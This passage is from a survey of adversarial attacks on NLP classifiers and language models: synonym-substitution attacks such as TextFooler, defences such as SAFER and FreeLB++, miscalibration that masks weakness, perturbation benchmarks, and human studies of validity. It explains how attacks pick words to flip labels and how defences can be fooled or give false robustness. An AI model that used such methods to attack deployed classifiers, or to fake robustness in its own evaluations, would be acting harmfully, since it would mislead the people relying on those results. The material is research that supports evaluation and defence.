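*SAFER* (2020) avoids this problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by related ones, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Let g(X, c) be the share of random copies of X that get label c. A text and a permitted alteration of it have many random copies in common, so their shares can differ by at most some number q, which depends on how far the lists of substitutes overlap. If y is the correct label, the answer is certain to survive every permitted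 substitution when

g(X, y) − q ≥ g(X, c) + q for every other label c.

If 90% of the copies of a review are classified as positive, 10% as negative, and q is 0.3, an attacker can push the positive share no lower than 60% and the negative share no higher than 40%, so the review is safe. If q is 0.45, those limits become 45% and 55%, and the method can't guarantee that the review is safe, although it may be.

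The random replacements can hurt ordinary accuracy. In the causal-intervention paper's tests, SAFER gained some robustness only by lowering its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. That paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. The proof also covers only the listed substitutes, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different thesaurus or misspells a word. RanMASK, a later method, hides random words instead of replacing them, so it doesn't require the attacker's list.

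### A common test for eleven defences

Charmer and the attack on DARCY responded to specific defences, but much of the rest of the field developed in parallel. The BERT-Attack and BAE papers presented their methods as improvements on TextFooler, and earlier work on embedding training mostly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary texts. Papers on defences tended to test against very few attacks, each with its own synonyms, query limits and cap on changed words, so their results were as hard to compare as the attacks' success rates.

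Li and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences, ten existing ones and their own FreeLB++, on BERT under the same rules. Each attack could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. It could change up to 30% of the words in AG News stories and up to 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews. It could make at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news story. Defenders were not allowed to see the attackers' synonym lists. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the defences, and the figures under attack are based on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

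| Defence | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
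| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

Training on adversarial examples doubled accuracy under TextFooler on AG News with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the model still got most of the attacked stories wrong. FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler on both datasets, but against BERT-Attack on AG News it did worse than RanMASK, plain FreeLB and even training on adversarial examples. A paper that used only one of these attacks could therefore have ranked the defences quite differently.

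Defences that rely on synonym lists also did better when they could use the attacker's list. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and two other defences gained 11 and 16 points. Some earlier papers had given defences this advantage, which a defender could not expect against a real attacker.

Even a shared benchmark does not establish how well a defence works. Gupta and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News with TextFooler, as the benchmark did, but without its limit on queries. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 79.6% in the benchmark and 81.8% in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Training on adversarial examples lowered the rate to 58.9% in the benchmark but to 80.9% in their tests. SAFER lowered it to 66.1% in the benchmark but raised it to 84.3% in their tests. The query limit may explain part of the difference, and the two teams probably also set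 up the defences differently.

In the benchmark, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6% when Li and colleagues counted the votes of the random copies instead of averaging their scores. If nearly all copies vote the same way, swapping one word leaves the count at or near 100%, so a score-based attack gets no signal about which swaps help. Li and colleagues thought the comparison might be unfair because no effective attack on voting existed, and they advised researchers to average the scores when testing a defence.

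### False robustness from overconfident models

Even without voting, a model's weak points can be hidden in the same way, and its developers may not notice. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, traced this to poor calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, but a badly calibrated one may report nearly 100% for everything, including its mistakes.

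To see why this defeats an attack, take a classifier with two labels whose raw score for "negative" exceeds its score for "positive" by a margin m. Its confidence in "negative" is

1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

For a certain review the margin is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Deleting the word "contrived" lowers the margin to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82, so TextFooler gives "contrived" an importance of 0.06 and can compare it with the other words. If all the model's margins are multiplied by 20, these two become 40 and 30, and both confidences are within a ten-trillionth of 1. The single-precision arithmetic commonly used in neural networks rounds both to exactly 1. The importance of "contrived" is now zero, as it is for most other words, so the attack has no basis for choosing which word to replace first or which replacement brings it closer to success.

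Multiplying the margin by 20 makes it harder for the attack to find altered texts that fool the model, but it doesn't make the model safer. The margin's sign never changes, so every altered text that fooled the old model also fools the new one.

Raina and colleagues made this change to DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on short film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the change did not alter the label the model gave to any text. They found the same effect in DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image research, which reached 56.5% accuracy under attack. The model trained this way had an average confidence of 99.97% on ordinary reviews but an accuracy of 87.9%. A training step that rescales the gradients caused the effect. Adding that step to ordinary training, without any defence, produced 47.2% accuracy under attack.

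The remedy is temperature scaling at test time. The tester divides all raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into confidences:

P(c) = e^(s_c / T) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ / T),

where s_c is the score for label c and the sum runs over all labels. In the example, T = 20 would undo the multiplication and bring back 0.88 and 0.82. In practice the tester chooses the T that makes the confidences fit the correct labels best on a separate set of texts. The attack then runs on the rescaled model, and the altered texts it finds go to the original model. With this correction, DDi-AT's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 18.4%, almost the same as the 17.8% of the undefended model.

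A well-known 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences for image classifiers worked by masking gradients. These defences made the gradients useless as a guide for the attacker, but the adversarial images still existed and other methods could find them. Most of the text attacks in Raina and colleagues' tests need only the model's scores, not its gradients, but they fail for much the same reason.

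An outsider who sees only rounded confidences cannot rescale the scores. Raina and colleagues also attacked an ordinary model and reused the altered texts on DDi-AT, which lowered its accuracy, though not as far as temperature scaling did. Overconfidence may therefore slow a real attacker down. But it also makes tests overstate how many small changes the model can withstand, and a tester with access to the scores can easily check for it.

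Raising the temperature during training can also bring a smaller but real improvement. The model's raw scores must then be further apart to produce the same confidence, which leaves more distance between a text and the point where its label flips. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8% even after the test-time correction, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point.

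The 2021 benchmark did not include this correction, so some of FreeLB++'s lead could be illusory in the same way. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, but in their experiments plain FreeLB reached 19.5% under TextFooler, less than two points above the undefended model.

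## What one attack or one fixed test set leaves out

A test with TextFooler, even one corrected for overconfidence, measures only how well a model handles synonyms. Tamber and colleagues' retrained rerankers would have seemed robust in a test that used only inserted sentences, but misspellings still fooled them.

A fixed test set can include many kinds of change, but its makers can only test for weaknesses that they thought of or that models had at the time. Both gaps are examples of the narrow coverage that Chen and colleagues criticized. The evidence mostly supports their criticism, and it also shows that the most damaging change depends on the task as well as the model.

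### AdvGLUE, a fixed set made from 14 attacks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. One task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and another is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. The other three ask whether one text follows from another or answers it. The result, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test items of these types:

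- Word changes: typos, TextFooler's synonyms, BERT-Attack's substitutes, synonyms from HowNet, and a gradient-based mixture of all these.
- Sentence changes: paraphrases with a new structure, and irrelevant additions such as a random web link or "and true is true" repeated five times.
- Items that people wrote themselves or produced from templates, for example to test negation or reasoning about numbers.

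For the word changes and paraphrases, Wang and colleagues attacked BERT, its successor RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three, and dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set if at least four of them gave it its original label.

TextFooler flipped the model's label for 95.4% of the film reviews, but only 9.0% when counting just the texts that passed every filter. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, though their own breakdown gives a lower share for the texts that crowdworkers read. Automatic filters had already removed 60–80% of the texts. The crowdworkers disagreed with one another about 30–40% of the rest and gave another 20–30% a new label, so these two problems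 affected 50–70% of the texts they read.

The table shows percentage accuracy for most item types. The averages in the last two rows are over tasks, so they don't equal the column averages.

| Kind of item | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 32.0 | 57.2 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| TextFooler's synonyms | 42.0 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 65.1 |
| BERT-Attack's substitutes | 45.2 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
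| New sentence structure | 44.9 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Irrelevant additions | 24.2 | 41.9 | 37.7 | 47.2 |
| Templates on negation and the order of events | 16.3 | 37.8 | 66.9 | 45.1 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 23.2 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 52.1 |
| Written by people to fool a model | 13.5 | 16.6 | 29.0 | 22.8 |
| Average on AdvGLUE | 33.7 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Average on ordinary GLUE | 85.8 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 92.7 |

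These models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform. DeBERTa, the best of them, averaged 92.7% on ordinary items but only 74.9% on items with typos and 47.2% on items with irrelevant additions. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues don't give a separate ordinary score for each kind of item. The lowest scores are on items that people wrote from scratch. These have no unaltered originals to compare against, so a model may fail them because they are hard rather than because it is fragile.

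The FreeLB column shows how an average can hide opposite effects on different kinds of change. Training RoBERTa with FreeLB raised its average only from 50.2% to 50.5%, but accuracy rose by 29 points on the templates and fell by 4 to 8 points on typos, TextFooler's synonyms and BERT-Attack's substitutes. A company worried about typos would have been better off without the defence. RobTest makes these differences visible by reporting separate scores for eight kinds of change.

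The filtering also ties AdvGLUE to the models of its time. Every generated text had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa, which helps explain why BERT scored worse than random guessing on all five tasks. The texts also worked on ELECTRA, which played no part in the selection and averaged only 41.7%. But the filter removed texts that fooled only one model, and an attack on that model would find those texts. The set also can't include weaknesses that first appeared in later models. A high score for a new model therefore shows mainly that it no longer makes the mistakes BERT and RoBERTa shared.

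### FLUKE, where the damage depends on the task

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) avoided this kind of selection by altering texts without using a victim model to choose the changes. The changes were drawn from linguistics and covered spelling, capital letters, word formation, sentence structure, meaning, connecting words, casual style and Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. Others swapped in old-fashioned words, changed the text's length, or replaced names and objects with ones from regions that training data probably covers thinly. GPT-4o made the changes and people checked them, leaving around 100 altered texts for each kind of change in each task.

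The score counts every item on which the model's answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If oᵢ is 1 when the model gets original text i right and 0 when it doesn't, and mᵢ is the same for the altered text, then the "unrobustness" over N texts is

U = (100 / N) × Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|.

Some changes to a text, especially negation, change the correct answer, so the model has to change its answer too. The usual robustness test covers only changes that leave the correct answer the same.

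Otmakhova and colleagues tested eight models, from BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on up to six tasks. The table shows U for GPT-5.

| Task | Misspelling | Capital letters | Active to passive | Singlish | Other regions' names and objects | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 7.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Finding names in a text | 7.3 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 22.0 | 10.5 |
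| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | 1.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 25.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 16.7 |
| School mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Following instructions | 6.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 23.0 |

A tester who tried only misspellings on film reviews would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5, although negation changed whether it was right on one review in six. Capital letters hardly matter in mathematics, but they matter when the task is to find names or when an instruction is about capitals. The 22.0 for names from other regions needs care, because across the models most of those changes were improvements, as the models recognised the unfamiliar names more easily.

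A model that handles one kind of change well may handle another badly. On the pronoun task, misspellings affected Claude 3.5 on 2.0% of the texts and BERT on 11.2%, but replacing a word with a synonym, an idiom or an invented word affected Claude 3.5 on 18.0% and BERT on 8.0%. Larger models also don't improve equally on every kind of change. Between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, U on mathematics fell from 10 to 2 for misspellings, so a test set containing only misspellings would have made the problem look nearly solved. For negation, U fell only from 22 to 17, and it was 18 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

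Small gaps in these results mean little. With 100 texts, the confidence interval around Claude 3.5's 18.0% runs from about 12% to 27%. Unlike the other general-purpose models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. DeepSeek R1 had a U of at least 8 for every kind of change on the name-finding task, so this could be random variation as much as fragility.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase in 2026

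Newer models show the same unevenness when the change preserves the question's meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from widely used benchmarks in four ways: they changed words, for example with typos, split words or extra spaces; padded the question with quotation marks, spaces or new lines; added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase; or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. In checks by a language model and three annotators, 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the crucial information.

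The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
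| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Whether GPT-5 or the small Llama model looks more robust depends on the attack. The two are about equally fragile to word changes. Padding lowered the Llama model's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by less than one, but paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and didn't lower the Llama model's at all.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. But step-by-step reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy much more than its robustness. The average loss from typos, deleted function words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

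Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models they tested, before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure includes any reordering, even a swap between two nearly tied models, so it doesn't mean that the best model usually lost its place.

The small losses under paraphrase may reflect the paraphraser more than the models' robustness. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may make questions easier by standardising their language. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) makes a related criticism of paraphrase tests in general. Testers usually produce rewordings with a preset strategy and check that the results are varied and keep the meaning, but don't search for the wordings most likely to make a model fail. A model may therefore pass only because the test left those wordings out.

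### Changes in combination

Real texts often contain several of these changes at once, and most tests apply them one at a time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested two together. One was typos, and the other was a set of rules that rewrites a question in the style of someone who has learned English as a second language. They gave four models the original questions, each change alone, and both changes together. If Δ is the loss compared with the original questions, the interaction between the two is

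δ = (Δ_style + Δ_typos) − Δ_both.

At zero, the losses simply add up. A negative δ means that the combination does more harm than the two separate results would suggest.

GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally written. Heavy typos reduced this to 91.0%, a loss of 5.8 points. The rewriting rules based on Arabic reduced it to 71.7%, a loss of 25.1 points. Both together reduced it to 64.6%, a loss of 32.2 points, so δ is 5.8 + 25.1 − 32.2 = −1.3 points. In this case a tester could have estimated the combined loss by adding the two separate losses, but would have needed to measure both, because typos alone account for less than a fifth of it.

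The loss from combined changes doesn't always equal the sum of the losses from each change alone. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost on average about 11 points less than the sum, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than the sum in scored conversations. The more harmful change also varied by task. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 19.6 points to the rewriting rules and 5.8 to heavy typos, but in instruction following it lost 14.1 to the rules and 25.5 to the typos.

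The size of these losses is less certain than their variety. Human raters found that 27–40% of the rewritten questions, depending on the rules, had lost meaning or information needed for the task, as had 37% of those with heavy typos. So some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that nobody could have answered as intended. Liu and colleagues also warn that the rules don't represent how Arabic speakers, or any other group, write.

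Romanou and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, though only to one model, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, and on one benchmark, MMLU. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the order of the two changes mattered. Testing every combination is impractical, because 20 changes give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, and the amount of each change, such as the number of typos, can also vary.

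### What toolkits offer

The obvious remedy for relying on a single attack is software that includes many. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) brought four kinds of test into one program: attacks on the model, changes applied without looking at the model, ready-made test sets, and subpopulations. A subpopulation is a part of an existing test set whose items have something in common, such as film reviews of fewer than 50 words, so testing one requires no altered text.

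Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, also include attacks and subpopulations, but their main contribution is a long list of changes. Twenty of these suit almost any task, and another 60 are each designed for a particular one. They argue that a task's core defects are hard to find with general changes. For example, a model may have to judge what a reviewer thinks of the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". One of TextFlint's changes turns this into "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries". The right answer about the burgers is still "positive", but a model that relies on the tone of the whole sentence may get it wrong. Typos and synonyms would not test for this error. Gui and colleagues tested 95 models and systems, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on this type of task.

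A long list of tests still leaves the user to decide which to run. Goel and colleagues call this the paradox of choice, and say that tools such as *TextAttack* help people write tests but give little guidance on which to write. A toolkit's developers can't make that choice in advance because it depends on each user's aims and resources. Someone guarding a spam filter needs attacks, since spammers will try them, while someone worried about unfair treatment of a group needs texts that mention that group. Attacks also take a lot of computing, whereas a test on a subpopulation can reuse answers the model has already given. Goel and colleagues offer questions about the task, the goal, the resources and earlier results to narrow the choice, but admit that they have no general solution.

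Their trial with Salesforce, a business software company, shows why the first test a team chooses may miss a model's largest weakness. The team behind Salesforce's sentiment classifier mainly wanted to know whether the model was biased against particular groups. Tests on texts containing nine identity-related words found no loss of accuracy. The testers then tried other subpopulations and found that the model did up to 18% worse on certain topics. Simulated typing errors and paraphrases reduced its performance by 6%, and an outside dataset reduced it by 5%. The tests took three hours, used no adversarial attacks, and covered 172 subpopulations, 12 of which showed a significant loss.

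Four years later, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) still described robustness testing as fragmented, with no unified metrics or benchmarks.

### The case for fixed sets

Fixed sets have advantages over attacks that generate new texts for every model. They need far fewer queries, because each item takes only one. All of AdvGLUE takes 4,978 queries, while TextFooler, at the 166 queries per review that Jin and colleagues reported, would need 166,000 for a thousand short film reviews. Every model is also tested on the same texts, so the scores don't depend on how each tester set up the attack.

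Wang and colleagues also make an argument about quality, citing an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of the texts from an automatic attack may be valid. In that case, more than a third have the wrong label, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Otmakhova and colleagues paid 7,233 euros to have crowdworkers check the altered texts for FLUKE's four classification tasks. A fixed set needs this check only once for all later testers, but a fresh attack on each model produces new texts that need their own check, which they probably won't get.

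Fixed test sets become less useful over time. Developers may tune their models to a public test, deliberately or not, and Goel and colleagues and Gui and colleagues warn that repeated testing on the same data inflates results. Wang and colleagues therefore kept AdvGLUE's test items secret and had developers submit their models to a server. Secrecy prevents direct tuning, but it doesn't update the test to cover the weaknesses of newer models. The problem is worse for fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, because attackers adapt to each new defence.

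FLUKE and TextFlint partly avoid this problem because they provide their methods for altering texts along with the altered texts. A tester can apply the same kinds of change to new originals, including a company's own data, and still compare results for each kind. Neither method searches for wording that fools the model under test, so an attack is still needed to find out how bad a weakness can get. A fixed set is better suited to checking, after every update, that the model hasn't got worse at something it used to do well, which is how Goel and colleagues recommend using old tests in general.

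## Whether altered texts keep their meaning

A flipped label counts towards an attack's success rate even if the original label no longer fits the altered text, as may have happened when TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling". If an attack flips 90% of a model's labels, and the original label still fits 60% of those altered texts, the attack has shown real errors on only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the texts.

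That product is a minimum, because an attack usually stops at the first flip it finds, and a longer search might have found a valid one. Researchers have therefore studied validity both by asking people to judge the altered texts and by tightening the attack's constraints to see how often it still succeeds.

Many testers still assume that synonym attacks don't change a text's meaning. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which examines language models as judges of long answers, uses TextFooler and DeepWordBug to alter the answers and calls such changes "semantics-preserving".

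### Label, meaning, grammar and suspicion

An altered text can keep its label and still lose part of its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" the writer has ever seen. The TextFooler attack changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the meaning of the phrase. Readers still gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, probably because the rest of it was negative. A model that classified this review as positive was therefore wrong about the label, even though the attack did not meet its own requirement to preserve meaning.

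An altered text can keep its label but become ungrammatical. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is bad English but still unfavourable. A text can also keep its label and be grammatical, yet seem to a reader like something no person would write.

To check whether an altered text keeps its label, testers show people only that text and ask them to classify it. To check whether it keeps its meaning, they have to show people both the original and the altered version. To check whether it looks suspicious, they show people a mixture of real and altered texts and ask which ones a computer has changed.

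### Asking people about meaning

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples from each attack and dataset and had ten crowdworkers judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An example counted as keeping the meaning if its average rating was at least 4.

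TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, so neither reached the standard. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the same answer.

The wording of the question matters. Judges in earlier studies often had to say how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call passages similar when they share most of their words. Many of these studies were also small. TextFooler's designers used two judges, and BAE's and BERT-Attack's used three each. In a later example, *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers recruited by the test's builders found at least 85% of the altered prompts acceptable.

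Morris and colleagues also checked whether the altered texts were grammatical and whether people could spot them. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. When judges had to tell real film reviews from ones TextFooler had altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

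### From single words to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) gave a much harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust!*, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. Crowdworkers rated single word swaps from 1 to 7, with each swap shown in an 11-word stretch of text. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

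Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues called an altered text valid only if every swap in it was valid. If p is the share of valid swaps and q(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the expected share of valid texts is

q(1) × p + q(2) × p² + q(3) × p³ + …

Each TextFooler swap has a 24% chance of being valid, so a text with two swaps has a 5.8% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Across all the texts, the chance was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

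Nobody judged the complete texts, so these figures depend on the assumption that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues think the estimates are too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But they could also be too low, because if good swaps tend to occur in the same texts, more texts will contain only good ones. In the extreme case, where each text has either only good swaps or only bad ones, roughly 24% of TextFooler's texts would be valid. The rule is also strict, since one poor substitute for a minor word makes the whole text invalid.

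Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the source of the bad swaps. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws from all the senses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym is "commend". PWWS may also use "urge" or "advocate", which belong to another sense. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News stories, 20.2% got a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% got one in the wrong sense.

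Other sources of substitutes contained even fewer true synonyms. Among 30 candidates for a word, the embeddings that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. BERT supplied 0.08 when the original word was hidden and 0.14 when it was visible. At least 27 of the 30 candidates had no listed relation to the original word.

These counts probably make the substitutes look somewhat worse than they are. Chiang and Lee used software, which can make mistakes, to decide which sense a word had, and a substitute can fit a sentence without being in WordNet's list. They also counted the candidates before the attacks' filters had removed any. Even so, calling these methods "synonym attacks" overstates how closely the words on their starting lists match the originals in meaning.

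### Asking people for the label

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy had 378 people read original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The readers labelled each review positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also compared some altered reviews with the originals and rated how well each kept the original meaning, from 1 to 4. The table shows five of the nine attacks.

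| Texts | Labelled correctly | Thought to be computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |

People's accuracy in labelling texts altered by TextFooler, the genetic attack and two other attacks did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals. On texts altered by BAE, they did little better than chance. Yet they found BAE's texts less suspicious than those of most other attacks, probably because BAE picks substitutes that fit the sentence.

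Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. This overstates the damage, because people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. The attacks account for only the difference of about 17 percentage points. Suppose that a share c of the altered texts had switched to the opposite sentiment and that people labelled everything as accurately as they labelled the originals. Then

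0.7186 = 0.8878 × (1 − c) + 0.1122 × c,

which gives c ≈ 0.22. If the damaged texts had instead become so unclear that people guessed, it would take about 44% of them to produce the same result. The labels alone don't show which of these happened.

Unclear meaning seems to explain much of readers' suspicion that a computer had altered a text. They suspected this of 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear".

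### Asking people to write the attacks

If the algorithms were simply bad at English, people should be able to make better adversarial examples. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to alter 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar. As they worked, the crowdworkers could see which words most influenced the prediction of the victim model, a version of RoBERTa, and how each change affected it.

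The workers flipped the model's label for 48.8% of the reviews. While practising on other reviews, where they didn't have to keep the meaning or grammar, they had succeeded 86% of the time. A second group of people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Of the workers' successful examples, 58% still had the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for BAE. These last four percentages leave out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, so they may be a little high.

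The workers' examples were about as natural as the machines'. Those that worked and kept the sentiment took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler. But the workers could not try thousands of substitutes, as an algorithm can. Researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower success rate than the crowdworkers. Flipping a good classifier's label by changing single words, without changing what the text says, therefore seems hard in itself. People under pressure to flip the label may also bend the rules, much as an attack exploits a loose filter.

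### Why the figures differ

These studies asked different questions, which explains much of the gap between their apparent validity rates of 4%, 86% and 93% for TextFooler's successful texts.

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap keeps the meaning of a short fragment | 24% of swaps valid, so an estimated 4% of texts |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether all the changes keep the meaning of the passage | 3.28 out of 5 |
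| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text keeps the original's meaning | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text is positive or negative | 85.9% correct, against 88.78% for all originals |
| Mozes and colleagues | How positive or negative the altered text is | 93% kept the original sentiment |

A review contains many clues to the writer's opinion, so its label can still be correct after several bad word swaps. A judge who looks at one swap at a time never sees the other clues. The datasets also differ. Hauser and colleagues used Yelp reviews and AG News, which has four categories and no sentiment to preserve.

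The most direct test of whether a sentiment classifier made a mistake is whether the altered text's correct label stayed the same. By that measure, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors, but many of BAE's are not. Keeping the label isn't enough if the test is meant to show that a model can't handle synonyms, because "neatest" is not a synonym of "dullest". Chen and colleagues propose a standard between label preservation and synonymy, in which a text must keep its label and the part of its meaning that the label depends on, but none of these studies measured that directly.

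### Why automatic filters let bad texts through

An attack may try hundreds of altered versions of a text, too many for people to check, so its designers use software to judge whether each one keeps the original meaning. The usual filter accepts a version only if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is at least a set minimum. This works poorly when two texts share nearly all their words, as an altered version and its original do.

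John Morris demonstrated the problem in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* by attacking the filters. His attack replaced words with antonyms instead of synonyms and tried to keep the similarity score high. In one case, it changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, the filter in TextFooler and BAE, gave the pair a similarity of 0.93. An entailment model correctly changed its answer to "contradiction", but an ordinary attack would have counted that as the model's error.

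Morris also compared the encoder's scores on sentence pairs that people had marked as having the same or different meanings. He measured the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The encoder reached 0.827 on ordinary question pairs but only 0.608 on pairs designed to share most of their words.

Chiang and Lee found similar gaps in other filters:

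- A threshold on word similarity removed antonyms almost perfectly, but it was not much better than guessing at separating synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense.
- The Universal Sentence Encoder gave antonyms and true synonyms much the same scores. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, and many attacks set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower.
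- LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. They put an average of 4.37 into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and it reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

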